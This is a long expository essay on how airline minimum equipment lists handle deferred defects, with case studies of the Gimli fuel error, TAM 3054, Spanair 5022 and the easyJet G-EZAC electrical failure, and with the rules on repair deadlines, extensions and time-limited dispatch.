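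The aircraft left with about half the fuel that the crew thought it had. Pearson had checked the arithmetic in Montreal, and it was correct, but the factor used in it was wrong. The crew ordered another stick check in Ottawa, but they used almost the same wrong factor and got the figure they expected.

Nobody involved in Montreal had been trained to do the calculation. On larger aircraft, a third crew member worked out the fuel load, but the 767 flew with two pilots. Air Canada's flight managers thought the job belonged to maintenance, while the head of aircraft maintenance said it didn't and that he didn't know whose job it was. The entry was marked (M) and referred to a separate manual of deactivation procedures, which the technicians did not consult. Lockwood thought those documents probably did assign the calculation to maintenance, though not clearly. The manual's wording for the fuel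 placard gave the quantity in pounds.

The written condition was workable, as people elsewhere had shown, but Air Canada had not made sure that the people applying it knew how. Before the aircraft left Edmonton, the fueller and the pilots there knew how to convert between litres and kilograms. Nine days before the accident, United Air Lines mechanics in San Francisco had worked out the fuel in kilograms for an Air Canada 767 with blank gauges, although they normally used other units.

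Air Canada's lawyer described the gauges, the minimum equipment list and the manual check as three safety nets that separate chains of events had defeated. Lockwood disagreed that the chains were separate, because the loss of the gauges sent the crew to the list, and the list led them to the manual check. The check was also meant to confirm gauge readings, but the crew were using it to replace them. It was adequate as a second source of information, but without the gauges, nothing else in the cockpit could show the crew that it was wrong.

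According to the *Recommendations* in Lockwood's report, Air Canada simplified the conversion charts and made other improvements, and Honeywell improved the processor's design. The airline also assigned responsibility for the fuel calculation.

### TAM 3054: a deferral the list did allow

On 17 July 2007, an Airbus A320 operated by TAM Airlines landed on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo and did not slow down as expected. It ran off the side near the far end, crossed a main road and hit a building and a fuel station. All 187 people aboard and 12 people on the ground died.

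The aircraft had one working thrust reverser, a device that redirects an engine's thrust forward to help it stop. The accident summary *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007* records that the airline, TAM, had released the aircraft four days before the accident with the right engine's reverser deactivated under its minimum equipment list. A week after the accident, Airbus (2007) confirmed in a message to operators that the list permitted this and that TAM's procedure matched the current master list.

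Airbus had changed that procedure after several incidents in which a pilot forgot to bring both thrust levers back to idle for landing. Under the older version, pilots brought both levers to idle and then moved only the lever for the engine with the working reverser into reverse. The new version required them to set both levers to idle before touchdown and then move both into reverse, as they would with two working reversers, because moving the levers together makes it harder to leave one behind.

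The new method added 55 metres to the landing distance. *Accident Investigation* (de Camargo, 2012), a paper by a member of CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre, reports that some TAM pilots told investigators they would still use the old method because they thought it was better. Their preference made some sense at Congonhas, where the main runway was 1,945 metres long and had no safety area beyond either end. It also meant that having the correct text in the airline's list did not ensure that all its pilots would follow it.

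The flight recorder shows that this crew had followed the new procedure exactly on their previous landing, in Porto Alegre. At Congonhas it recorded the left lever moving to idle just before touchdown and into reverse about two and a half seconds after the first wheels touched. It recorded the right lever in the climb position until the crash. On the A320, a lever above idle prevented the automatic brakes from engaging and the ground spoilers from rising. These wing panels reduce lift after landing and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The pilots first pressed the brake pedals about six seconds after touchdown.

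These recordings do not prove where the lever itself was. According to FlightGlobal's account of CENIPA's *Final Report A* (2009), investigators could not verify its position from the wreckage, so they considered two hypotheses. The lever might have been in the right place while the engine received a false signal, or the pilot might have left the lever where the recorder showed it. They estimated the probability of the false signal during landing at one in 25 billion flight-hours. CENIPA considered the first explanation highly unlikely, which makes the second much stronger but does not prove it. The accident summary *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007* is more definite, and says that the investigation attributed the accident to the pilots' failure to realise that the lever was above idle.

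It is harder to say how much the deferred reverser contributed. The missing reverse thrust from one engine does not account for the crash, since the aircraft had also lost its spoilers and automatic brakes while the right engine kept producing power. The deferral may have mattered more by giving the pilots a reason to think about the two levers differently. The recorded movements resemble the old procedure with only one lever brought to idle. But the old procedure also began with both levers at idle, so a preference for it cannot by itself explain what happened, and nobody knows what the pilot intended.

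TAM had expanded quickly, and de Camargo describes concern that it was hurrying new pilots into service. The commission could not properly assess the training either, because it did not have every version of the training programme used before the accident. The co-pilot was experienced but had only 237 hours on the A320.

Inspectors can review a lever procedure when they approve an airline's list, and a captain can read it before departure, but neither can check that the pilot will move the levers correctly at the end of the flight. With a maintenance procedure, a mechanic can look at the locked reverser or pulled circuit breaker before the aircraft leaves. That check is good only until someone changes what the mechanic saw, as Ouellet did in Montreal.

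From at least April 2006, Brazil's civil aviation authority studied a rule requiring airlines to have all thrust reversers working for landings on a wet runway at Congonhas, a condition that a dispatcher could have checked. It released a draft ready for approval in December 2006, seven months before the accident, but approved the rule only in May 2008. De Camargo believes that the rule could have prevented the crash. Under the rule, TAM would have had to repair the reverser or send the aircraft elsewhere when the runway was wet, and the outcome would not have depended on how the pilot moved the levers with one reverser locked.

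## Repair deadlines and extensions

An airline that defers a repair must make it by the deadline or stop flying the aircraft. The FAA treats the deadline as a maximum and expects airlines to make the repair as soon as practicable.

### The four repair categories

The master list puts each item in one of four categories. These are the deadlines for a fault that a pilot writes in the log at 10 a.m. on 26 January:

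| Category | Time allowed | Last day of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry states | Depends on the entry |
| B | 3 calendar days | 29 January |
| C | 10 calendar days | 5 February |
| D | 120 calendar days | 26 May (25 May in a leap year) |

The FAA gives the dates for B and C in its circular, and the date for D follows from the same method. The day the pilot records the fault does not count, so the three days in category B run from the start of 27 January to the end of 29 January. In this example, the airline has 86 hours to make the repair. It would have almost four days if the pilot had recorded the fault at the very start of 26 January, but only slightly more than three if the pilot had recorded it at the very end of that day.

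The day of discovery is the day someone records the fault, which may not be the day the equipment fails. If a crew notices a problem late in the evening and writes it up after midnight, the airline gets an extra day to repair it. Like the rule on faults found before take-off, this one relies on crews reporting promptly.

Category A entries can set the repair interval in calendar days, flight days, flights or hours. A flight day is a day on which the aircraft starts at least one flight, so days in the hangar do not count. If an entry allows three flight days and the aircraft flies on 27, 30 and 31 January, the interval ends on 31 January. A category B interval would have ended on 29 January, while the aircraft was still in the hangar. If the interval is set in flights or hours, the count starts when the airline defers the repair.

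The General Civil Aviation Authority (GCAA), which regulates aviation in the United Arab Emirates, uses the same four categories. Under its *Minimum Equipment List* (2020), an item can be in category D only if its absence does not adversely affect the crew's workload, the crew do not rely on it routinely or continuously, and their training and habits do not depend on it. An aircraft can fly for months without such an item because the pilots would hardly notice its absence.

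In the United States, an airline cannot use a minimum equipment list without a programme for repairing deferred items. The airline must track when it deferred and repaired each item. A supervisor reviews how many deferred items each aircraft has and, for each one, the reason for any delay, its length and the expected repair date. The airline must also plan to have the parts, staff and facilities available in time.

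### Extensions

An American airline can extend a category B or C deadline once, by up to the length of the original interval, without asking the FAA first. For the fault logged on 26 January, the latest deadline would move to 1 February in category B and 15 February in category C. The airline should notify its local FAA office within 24 hours of approving the extension, and the agency can revoke this privilege if the airline abuses it.

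The airline needs the FAA's permission for any further extension, and for even a first extension in categories A and D. Those two categories are presumably stricter because the regulator sets each category A interval for a particular item, and category D already gives the airline four months.

European texts call the same arrangement a rectification interval extension. The GCAA uses that term too, and says it amended its rules where necessary to bring them into line with EASA's requirements. They are still national rules, and EASA's own may differ in detail. The Emirati and American rules compare as follows:

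| | United States | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Categories the airline may extend itself | B and C | B, C and D |
| Number of extensions without permission | One | One, if the regulator has approved the airline's procedures |
| Longest extension | The original interval | The original interval |
| Notice to the regulator | Within 24 hours of approval | Within one month, or as the approved procedure specifies |

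The difference in notice matters most when the deadline is short. Even with a full extension, an airline must repair a category B item within six days. The FAA should therefore hear about the extension while the aircraft is still flying with the fault, in time to intervene. If an Emirati airline takes the full month to report, the aircraft may have been repaired more than three weeks before the regulator hears about the extension.

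The FAA requires airlines to have procedures for controlling extensions, but its circular does not list acceptable reasons. The GCAA is stricter and lets an airline extend a deadline only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair. The airline must have a plan for making the repair at the earliest opportunity, and it must tell the regulator what the original defect was and why it could not fix it in time. It keeps the record for 36 months so that auditors can look for abuse. A copy goes with the entry in the aircraft's technical log, where the crew can see that the original deadline has passed.

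The GCAA's examples of acceptable reasons include a shortage of parts from the manufacturer and being unable to get the equipment needed to diagnose the fault. In similar circumstances, the GCAA may let an airline fly outside its own list, case by case, as long as it stays within the master list. A shortage does not by itself suspend the deadline in either country. The airline still has to use its one extension and then ask the regulator for another.

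The GCAA also lets a captain fly with broken equipment outside the list in an emergency, when leaving the aircraft on the ground would probably endanger it or the people aboard.

### Why a deadline limits the risk

A simple calculation shows what the deadline does. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real equipment.

Suppose an aircraft has two identical units, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails on average once in 10,000 flying hours, independently of the other. On a two-hour flight, each unit has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing. If both work at departure, the chance of losing both is 2 in 10,000 squared, or 4 in 100 million. If one is already out of order, the chance of losing the other is 2 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times as high.

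The risk is the same on each flight between the deferral and the deadline. The deadline limits the number of these flights but does not make any of them safer.

Now suppose that each aircraft in a fleet flies 10 hours a day and that the airline always waits until the last permitted moment to make the repair. In a million flying hours, there will be about 200 first failures, 100 for each unit. With a three-day deadline, each of these leads to 30 hours of flying on one unit, during which the remaining unit has a 0.3% chance of failing. Since 0.3% of 200 is 0.6, the fleet loses both units about 0.6 times per million hours. The same method gives the other figures:

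| Repair deadline | Flying hours on one unit | Chance that the other unit fails first | Losses of both units per million flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the next flight | 1, on average | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 3 days | 30 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 10 days | 100 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 120 days | 1,200 | 11.3% | 18.4 |

The loss rate rises almost in proportion to the repair deadline. A ten-day deadline is 3.3 times as long as a three-day one, and the loss rate is about 3.3 times as high. A 120-day deadline is 40 times as long as a three-day one, but the loss rate is only 31 times as high because the fleet spends nearly a fifth of its flying hours with one unit already broken, which leaves fewer hours in which a first failure can occur. These figures exclude the rest of the day on which the fault is discovered and assume that the airline repairs both units after a double failure.

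The same arithmetic explains why extensions need to be rare. If the airline took a full extension on every ten-day deferral, the loss rate would almost double, from 2.0 to 3.8 per million hours. If it extended one deferral in twenty, the rate would rise by only about 5%. A parts shortage can push a fleet towards the higher figure, because many aircraft may need the same extension at once. An airline that restarts the repair period with a new log entry also increases the exposure, without the regulator seeing an extension.

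The calculation assumes that the two units fail independently, but they may not. The FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) warns that mistaken assumptions of independence are a leading cause of wrong conclusions in safety analyses. It gives the example of two control channels running identical software, where one programming error could affect both. If the cause of the first failure is still present, the second unit may be much more likely to fail than its usual rate suggests, and even a three-day deadline may be too long.

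A deadline in calendar days is also an imprecise limit on exposure. Over three days, an aircraft that flies 15 hours a day spends 45 hours with the fault, while one that flies 5 hours a day spends 15. A category A entry can avoid this by counting flying hours, but then the airline has to track the hours as well as the date.

Some defects are too risky to defer, however short the repair deadline. In the example, once one of the two units is broken, the other fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per flying hour, which is ten times EASA's upper limit for a hazardous condition. If losing both units were hazardous, the item would fail EASA's test even if the airline promised to repair it the next day.

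### Time-limited dispatch for engine controls

Categories B, C and D have standard repair intervals that don't depend on the item's failure rate. For computerised engine controls, engineers use failure rates to calculate how long an aircraft may fly with a fault, an approach called time-limited dispatch. SAE, an engineering standards body, describes it in *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018) as letting a fault-tolerant system run for a predetermined time with faults in its redundant parts.

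The method dates from the mid-1980s, when airliners began to use full authority digital engine control, a computer system that governs the engine's thrust with no mechanical system to take over if the electronics fail. Prescott and Andrews explain in *The Safe Dispatch of Aircraft with Known Faults* that delays and cancellations increased, even though the electronics were reliable and most critical functions had a backup, because airlines were still following dispatch rules written for the old mechanical controls. Those rules grounded aircraft for faults in parts that had a working backup.

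Time-limited dispatch allowed the aircraft to leave. The FAA first issued a policy on this kind of dispatch in October 1993 so that its offices would apply the same rules. According to the FAA's *Policy for Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) of Engines* (2001), a revision in June 2001 clarified the policy without adding requirements.

#### The two limits

Engineers are trying to prevent a loss of thrust control. For aeroplane turbine engines, the FAA normally counts a loss of control when the control system can no longer vary thrust between idle and 90% of the maximum. It also counts large uncommanded swings in thrust and an inability to keep the engine running within the FAA's operating requirements.

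One limit is that the control system should cause no more than one loss of thrust control per 100,000 engine flight hours, or 10 per million, averaged across all flying with and without faults. The FAA wanted electronic controls to be at least as safe and reliable as the mechanical ones they replaced. A manufacturer may propose a different rate if it can justify that rate for the intended aircraft.

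The other limit, which Prescott and Andrews take from the FAA's 2001 policy memorandum, applies while a particular fault is present. If the fault would raise the rate of losing thrust control above 100 per million hours, the aircraft cannot leave. Between 75 and 100, it may fly for a short time, and below 75 for a longer time. The manufacturer or operator sets the time for another category, mainly faults that do not affect the loss rate.

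A deteriorated engine control can therefore fail at up to ten times the permitted average rate, as long as engines spend little time in that condition. The limit on the fault also protects each individual flight, because without it a manufacturer could justify a very dangerous fault by showing that it was rare.

#### From a limit on losses to a limit on hours

Prescott and Andrews analyze an invented system with two channels, each of which performs two functions. The engine loses thrust control only if both channels fail. With everything working, the calculated loss rate is about 0.0003 per million hours. If one channel loses its second function, the rate rises to 75 per million hours, about 240,000 times as high.

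The jump is so large because the two channels share some components. Several combinations of failures could disable the function, and Prescott and Andrews assume the worst, in which a shared component has failed. The other channel then depends on a single part for the same function. The result falls exactly on the boundary between the two time limits, so they cautiously put the fault in the short-time category.

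A simplified calculation with their figures shows how the limit on the average loss rate restricts how long a fault may go unrepaired. The fault appears about 75 times per million hours in each channel, or 150 times across both. If the airline may leave it for 100 hours each time, the engines spend about 15,000 of every million hours with the fault. At 75 losses per million hours, those 15,000 hours produce about 1.1 losses, well below the limit of 10.

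If the airline could leave the fault for 1,000 hours, the average would come close to the limit. A real control system has many other possible faults, and their combined contribution also has to stay below 10 per million, so the manufacturer would have to allow fewer hours for each. A fault in the short-time category would probably get far fewer than 1,000.

*Time-Limited Dispatch*, a poster from the University of Nottingham, shows this trade-off by plotting the average loss rate against the time allowed for long-time faults, up to 3,000 hours. The manufacturer can use a graph like this to choose an interval that keeps the average within the limit.

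The FAA expects the analysis to include faults that the system does not detect, as well as aircraft sensors that the engine control relies on. If a fault needs repair within an approved time, the manufacturer should put that time limit in the airworthiness limitations section of the engine's maintenance instructions.

The answer also depends on the calculation method. Prescott and Andrews compared a Markov model, which calculates how often a system moves between healthy, faulty and failed states, with a simulation that generated random failures. The two gave different results for the same small system. In their earlier work, a simpler method that SAE also recommends agreed poorly with both. A manufacturer close to the limit might therefore pass with one method and fail with another, so the permitted hours are less exact than they look.

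#### Running the clock

If an airline knows when a fault appeared, it can measure the time allowed for repair from that moment, much as it would for an ordinary deferral. Airlines usually do this for short-time faults.

For long-time faults, airlines more often inspect the system at regular intervals. When mechanics find a fault, they assume that it appeared halfway between the last two inspections. If the limit is 400 hours and the airline inspects every 300, the mechanics treat a newly found fault as 150 hours old and have 250 hours left to repair it. The inspections can never be more than twice the limit apart, because the assumed age of a newly found fault would then exceed the limit.

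The midpoint is a fair estimate on average, so the method controls average exposure across the fleet. But the estimate can be wrong for any one aircraft, which leaves some with more exposure than others. In this example, a fault that appeared just after the previous inspection would already be 300 hours old when mechanics found it. The aircraft could fly with it for 550 hours in total, well over the nominal limit of 400.

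#### What the deadline cannot excuse

No single failure of the engine control may cause a hazardous engine effect in any condition in which the aircraft is allowed to leave. The FAA sets a separate requirement for overspeed, in which a rotor spins so fast that it could burst. If the electronic control provides the only protection, it must take at least two further independent faults to cause an uncontrolled overspeed, even when the aircraft leaves with a permitted fault. The probability of an uncontrolled overspeed must also be below 1 in 100 million per engine flight hour. A manufacturer cannot avoid these requirements by offering a shorter repair time.

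A second fault can also change the deadline for the first. Prescott and Andrews describe two faults that would each get the long time limit alone but together get the short one. When the short limit expires, the airline can repair both faults or just one. If it repairs just one, the aircraft may keep flying until the original deadline for the other.

Some combinations of faults keep the aircraft on the ground. In the invented system, one minor fault raises the loss rate to only 0.018 per million hours, so the long-time limit applies to its repair. If the other channel then loses its second function, the rate rises to 110 and the aircraft cannot leave. If the channel with the minor fault loses its second function instead, the rate is 75, the same as it would be without the minor fault, and the aircraft may still fly for a short time.

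## Combined defects and wrongly identified faults

Every entry in a minimum equipment list is based on the assumption that only the named item has failed. The provisos, the repair deadline and the analysis of the next critical failure all depend on that assumption. A mechanic who blames the wrong item will follow conditions written for a different fault. If something else is also broken, the aircraft leaves with less protection than the analysts counted on.

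Both assumptions are hard to confirm at the gate, where mechanics see symptoms and have little time to trace their causes. An accident in Madrid in 2008 raises doubts about the first assumption, and an electrical failure over France in 2006 shows what can happen when the second is wrong.

### Spanair 5022: a heater that was on at the wrong time

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, crashed while taking off from Madrid-Barajas airport. According to the accident summary *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, 154 of the 172 people aboard died. Lacagnina (2012), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the pilots had skipped critical checklist items and had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed. A take-off warning system should have alerted them, but it did not go off.

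The crew had already taxied out once that afternoon and come back. The probe that measures the temperature of the oncoming air was giving an abnormally high reading. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*, a newspaper account of the investigators' provisional report, puts the reading at 104°C. The probe's electric heater, which should run only in flight, was running on the ground.

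According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a mechanic then confirmed the fault, looked up probe heating in the minimum equipment list and opened the heater's circuit breaker. That stopped the heating, and the airline released the aircraft. The mechanics had not found out why the heater was on, according to *Conclusiones Spanair Congreso 21 04 2021* (2021), a set of conclusions from a congress on the accident.

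A heater that runs at the wrong time counts as inoperative, so the entry seemed to fit. But the term describes only how the equipment behaves, not the cause. The heater may have been faulty, or something else may have failed to cut off its power.

The likeliest candidate was a relay, an electrically operated switch, called R2-5. It responds to whether the aircraft is on the ground. GCS Safety's *Safety Sense* (2020), a trade magazine, explains that the same relay controls both the probe heater, which should work only in flight, and the take-off warning, which should work only on the ground. A relay stuck in its flight setting would therefore cause both of the faults seen in Madrid:

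| | Normal, in flight | Normal, on the ground | On the ground with the relay stuck in its flight setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe heater | On | Off | On |
| Take-off warning | Off | Available | Off |

If this is what happened, the mechanic removed a symptom of the relay fault and left the warning disconnected.

Investigators found many earlier cases in the worldwide MD-80 fleet of probe heating faults accompanied by a failed take-off warning. They could not prove that the relay had failed in Madrid, although the final report by Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, covers three analyses of it, in June 2009, October 2010 and March 2011. According to *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, investigators could not reliably establish why the warning failed. The heater and the warning could have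 failed for separate reasons, although a single relay fault is the simpler explanation. The same summary reports that the airline had applied its minimum equipment list incorrectly, but that investigators could not link this mistake to what followed.

*Revisión Independiente* (2017), a review published by COPAC, the Spanish professional body for commercial pilots, criticises the report for lacking rigour, particularly on flight operations. It does not assess the report's conclusions and recommendations, on the grounds that errors in the earlier chapters distorted them.

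GCS Safety notes that the list did not require anyone to check the take-off warning before releasing an aircraft with an inoperative probe heater, which was a gap whatever happened to the relay. A mechanic who made that check and found the warning not working would have had a more serious fault to deal with and a good reason to suspect the relay.

The commission recommended that EASA issue an interpretation on the need to identify the source of a malfunction before using a list. A strict requirement to do this for every fault would defeat much of the purpose of deferral, because an intermittent fault can take weeks to find. The FAA does apply a similar rule to nonessential furnishings. A narrower rule would have been enough in Madrid. If two items depend on the same part, the entry for one should require a test of the other.

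### The A319 that lost its substitute power supply

On 15 September 2006, an easyJet Airbus A319, registration G-EZAC, left Alicante for Bristol with 144 people aboard and one of its two main generators switched off. The generator had disconnected itself on the previous flight and the crew could not reset it. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the airline had dispatched the aircraft in accordance with its minimum equipment list (Ross, 2009, *Report on the serious incident to Airbus A319-111, registration G-EZAC near Nantes*).

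The master list allowed the aircraft to fly in this condition for up to ten days. A third generator, driven by the auxiliary power unit (a small turbine in the tail), had to replace the missing one throughout the flight. The aircraft had to stay at or below 33,500 feet, and the rest of the electrical generating system had to work normally.

The aircraft was cruising at 32,000 feet near Nantes when the pilots heard a loud clunk and the left side of the electrical system lost power. The essential network, which supplies the most critical equipment, normally draws its power from the left side, so it failed too. The effects included:

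- blank flight and navigation displays on the captain's side;
- loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust control;
- loss of all the radios for the rest of the flight;
- loss of the transponder and the collision-avoidance system for about ten minutes;
- loss of automatic control of cabin pressure, and of any way to release the passengers' oxygen masks.

Without the transponder signal, the aircraft disappeared from the controllers' radar screens. Another airliner was approaching at the same altitude, and the controllers told its crew to descend. Ross estimated that if nobody had intervened, the two would have passed through the same airspace about 19 seconds apart. The A319's co-pilot flew by hand to Bristol, where the aircraft landed safely.

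#### How one faulty unit disabled two supplies

The generator itself was probably not the problem. Each main generator has a control unit that measures the current at the generator and again further along the line. A large difference between the two suggests a short circuit, so the unit disconnects the generator. On the flight to Alicante, the left control unit recorded no current at the generator in one of the three electrical phases, but 90.9 amps further along the line. Investigators later found a bad contact in the unit that could produce false readings like this.

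On the flight to Bristol the error was in the opposite direction. The control unit recorded about 20 amps coming from the generator, although the generator was off. The unit's software treats current from a generator that is off as a sign that the switch connecting it has welded shut. It then locks open a second switch, through which other sources supply the left side, to stop them from feeding power back into the generator. The auxiliary generator was supplying the left side through that second switch, so the same unit had probably cut off the original generator on one flight and its substitute on the next.

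The engineer at Alicante chose an applicable entry, which covered a failure of the generator, its control unit or the connecting switch. The mistake was to assume that the rest of the system would work normally. A dead control unit might have done no harm, but this one still had power and could operate switches. The entry required no maintenance work, so nobody isolated the unit. EASA's model entry for a cockpit door lock, by contrast, requires mechanics to deactivate the lock so that it cannot work intermittently. Disconnecting a generator control unit might have other effects, but anyone who treats each item as either working or dead will not consider whether to disconnect it.

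#### The recovery that did not work

The pilots should have been able to restore the essential network by pressing a button that connects it to the right side. Airbus's data suggested that crews took about a minute on average to do this. After a similar failure on another A319 in October 2005, the crew recovered most of the affected systems in about 90 seconds.

The crew of G-EZAC reported that they pressed the button more than once and nothing happened. Its caption was unlit, and the button moves only one or two millimetres between settings, so the crew could not tell which setting they had selected. Investigators repeated the changeover many times on the ground, and it worked each time. They considered a temporary fault, a press of the wrong button and a quick double press that cancelled itself, but found no evidence for any of them.

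Airworthiness authorities had classed the loss of one main generator channel as a minor failure. Airbus's failure analysis assumed that crews would always take the corrective action in time. Ross considered the hazard more serious and recommended that EASA's guidance cover cases in which the crew act late or cannot complete the action. This also affects deferrals, because if a minimum equipment list entry depends on the crew's ability to switch to another power supply, both the switch and the crew's use of it are part of "the rest of the aircraft".

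#### What the list did not ask

One cause of the incident, according to Ross, was that the master list allowed dispatch with a generator out of order regardless of the aircraft's earlier electrical faults. In July, mechanics had worked repeatedly on the auxiliary generator, which the September flight would rely on, and on its control unit. The night before the incident, they replaced the left generator's control unit after it gave trouble. The new unit registered a fault during an engine test and should have been replaced too, but they reset it, it worked normally, and they released the aircraft.

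Ross thought they probably considered this fault spurious. He suggested that when the generator then disconnected on the flight to Alicante, maintenance staff may have blamed a known problem with memory chips. Three weeks earlier, Airbus had told operators that about 2,200 control units might contain defective chips, which had caused many disconnections across the fleet. A familiar explanation like this can make the actual fault harder to identify.

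It is less clear that a rule about past faults would have stopped the flight. Maintenance staff said the aircraft's record was not exceptional, and investigators found no sign that most of the earlier problems were still present. A rule strict enough to ground G-EZAC might have grounded many other A320-series aircraft, most of them with no fault more serious than a defective memory chip.

#### The changes afterwards

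The investigation led to 14 recommendations. One was to review whether aircraft should depart at all with a main generator inoperative. Another was to test the essential network's changeover before any such flight. The pre-flight procedure at Alicante had not included that test.

EASA's responses appear in the AAIB's *G EZAC Safety Recommendation Document* (2022). Airbus and EASA kept the deferral but added the test to the master list. The test can reveal a hidden fault in the changeover and reminds the pilots where the button is and what it does. The test applies only to the left generator, because a further failure after losing the right one does not threaten the essential network in the same way. EASA also exempted aircraft with relevant modifications, such as improved control-unit software. In November 2009, an airworthiness directive made an automatic changeover compulsory on the A320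 series.

The recommendation for a review is stronger in the AAIB's document than in Ross's report. The AAIB's version would require operators to try to identify the fault before departure, and would bar dispatch if a recurrence might seriously disrupt the aircraft's systems. EASA's response describes the changeover test but no duty to diagnose the generator fault. Leaving out that duty was probably reasonable. The faulty control unit had passed standard tests, and its manufacturer had to leave it powered for about two weeks before it tripped again, so a mechanic in Alicante would have been unlikely to find the bad contact between flights. The redesign protects the essential network even when nobody has found the fault.

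### How lists handle interactions

An entry can deal with a known interaction by requiring another item to work. The A319's list, for example, required the indications and warnings for the remaining main generator to work. The FAA tells airlines to refer to the other item by the exact title used in its own entry, so that a mechanic can find that entry and check whether the airline has already deferred the item.

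A stronger form is the instruction that a second item is "considered inoperative". The crew then cannot use that item, even if it works, until mechanics repair the original fault. Besides meeting the conditions for the original fault, the airline must list the second item on the dispatch release where one is used, carry out any maintenance or operations procedures for it, and observe its repair category.

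Both methods work only for interactions that someone foresaw when writing the list. For the rest, the FAA relies on the judgement of the airline's staff. It warns in its circular that a broken component in one system can affect another system, or limit what may be inoperative there. It says staff should be aware of how several failures and deferrals, including further failures en route, could together affect safety, but it gives no method for working this out.

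A dispatcher can spot some of the problems that deferrals cause in combination. Suppose one deferral keeps an aircraft below 33,500 feet and another forbids flight in icing conditions. Either limit may be easy to meet alone, but together they can prevent the aircraft from flying through or over a band of icy cloud. The dispatcher can see this by comparing the limits with the weather forecast. The dispatcher can also work out the combined effect on fuel if one deferral forces the aircraft to fly lower and another requires the auxiliary power unit to run throughout the flight.

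Shared parts inside the aircraft are much harder to spot. A list entry about probe heating would not lead a dispatcher to think of the take-off warning. On G-EZAC, the crew had read the conditions, discussed the generator with the previous captain and loaded extra fuel for the auxiliary power unit. They could not have known that the control unit for the generator they had switched off might disconnect the generator replacing it.

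### Why nobody can analyse every combination

The obvious remedy would be to work through the combinations in advance. If a list has n items, each can be paired with n − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of different pairs is n(n − 1)/2. The number grows roughly with the square of the length of the list, and groups of three grow faster still:

| Items on the list | Pairs | Groups of three |
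|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 |

If an engineer spent one hour on each pair, a list of 300 items would take 44,850 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Adding one more item would create 300 new pairs, and a modification to the aircraft could invalidate old results.

Even that would be less thorough than the existing analysis of single items, in which the engineer looks for the next critical failure. To do the same for pairs, the engineer would have to consider what else might fail after each pair. The other 298 items on the list alone would give about 13.4 million cases, and equipment that is not on the list can fail as well.

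Most of these pairs do not matter because the two faults are unrelated, like a broken reading light and a broken radio. Engineers could check only pairs of items that share a power supply, sensor, relay or function. If each of the 300 items had such a link with ten others, 1,500 pairs would remain, which one engineer could check in less than a year at the same rate.

This kind of screening seems well worth doing, and the manufacturer is best placed to do it because it has the wiring diagrams. It should pick out the heater and the take-off warning on the MD-82, since both depend on relay R2-5. It would be less reliable for G-EZAC, where the trouble came from a single faulty unit that could still give commands. To find that kind of problem, the engineer would have to consider how each item can misbehave as well as what happens without it.

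### Should there be a limit on open deferrals?

No one can examine every combination of defects beforehand, so an airline or regulator might cap the number of deferrals an aircraft can carry at once. The FAA requires a supervisory review of deferred items but does not set a number at which the supervisor must act. An airline could set its own cap, because its minimum equipment list may always be stricter than the master list.

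The best argument for capping the number of open deferrals is that it keeps the number of combinations people must assess manageable. Three deferrals form three pairs, which a dispatcher and captain can discuss before departure, but six form 15 pairs and ten form 45. A cap is also easy to check, and it does not depend on someone under time pressure deciding that a combination looks unsafe.

Risk accumulates even when deferrals do not interact. In the earlier example of two identical units, an aircraft with one already broken had a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing the other on a two-hour flight. With five independent deferrals of that kind, the chance of losing at least one of the five functions is about 1 in 1,000. The crew's workload also adds up. EASA may accept an operations procedure because its effect is minor, but a crew may not be able to comfortably manage six such procedures on the same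 approach.

The main objection to a cap is that the number of deferred defects is a poor measure of danger. One deferral was enough to make G-EZAC vulnerable, and one may have been enough in Madrid, so a cap would not have addressed the problem in either case. A cap could also ground an aircraft with eight trivial defects in unrelated systems while allowing another to depart with two that interact badly.

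A cap could also change how people report and repair faults. Pilots might hesitate to log a small defect if it would ground the aircraft, and an unrecorded defect is worse than a deferred one because nobody applies conditions to it. Mechanics working on an aircraft near the limit would have a reason to fix the quickest defects before the most important ones. Airlines might also describe several related faults as one.

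These objections apply more to a single fixed cap than to counting itself. It would be better to use the count to trigger a review. Once an aircraft had, say, four open deferrals that restricted the flight or added to the crew's work, an engineer would have to examine the combination before the next flight. Two deferred items that shared a power supply or a sensor could trigger the same review, whatever the total. Cosmetic defects would not count, so there would be much less temptation to leave them out of the log. The engineer would need the manufacturer's information on shared parts and the authority to order a repair, and should not be the person responsible for the flight departing on time.

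## Faults that return and deferrals that are renewed

Reviewers who only count open deferrals would miss any fault that mechanics have already signed off. Suppose a radio fails on Monday, works after a reset on Tuesday and fails again on Wednesday. On Tuesday night the aircraft has no open deferral for the radio, and the next crew has no reason to expect trouble from it.

Equipment can stay broken, or keep breaking, in several ways. An airline may defer a repair once and use all the time allowed. Mechanics may repair a fault in good faith and see it come back, perhaps because they treated the wrong part. Or someone may close the log entry without curing the fault, then defer it again as a new fault when it reappears, which restarts the deadline. Pilots can also leave a fault out of the log until the aircraft is back at its main base. These are the differences:

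| | Entries in the log | When the deferral's conditions apply | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long deferral | One, open throughout | On every flight | Runs once |
| Fault that returns after a repair | Several, each closed after real work | Only while an entry is open | New each time |
| Fault closed on paper and deferred again | Several, closed without a cure | Only while an entry is open | New each time, with nothing repaired |
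| Fault left unlogged | None | Never | Has not started |

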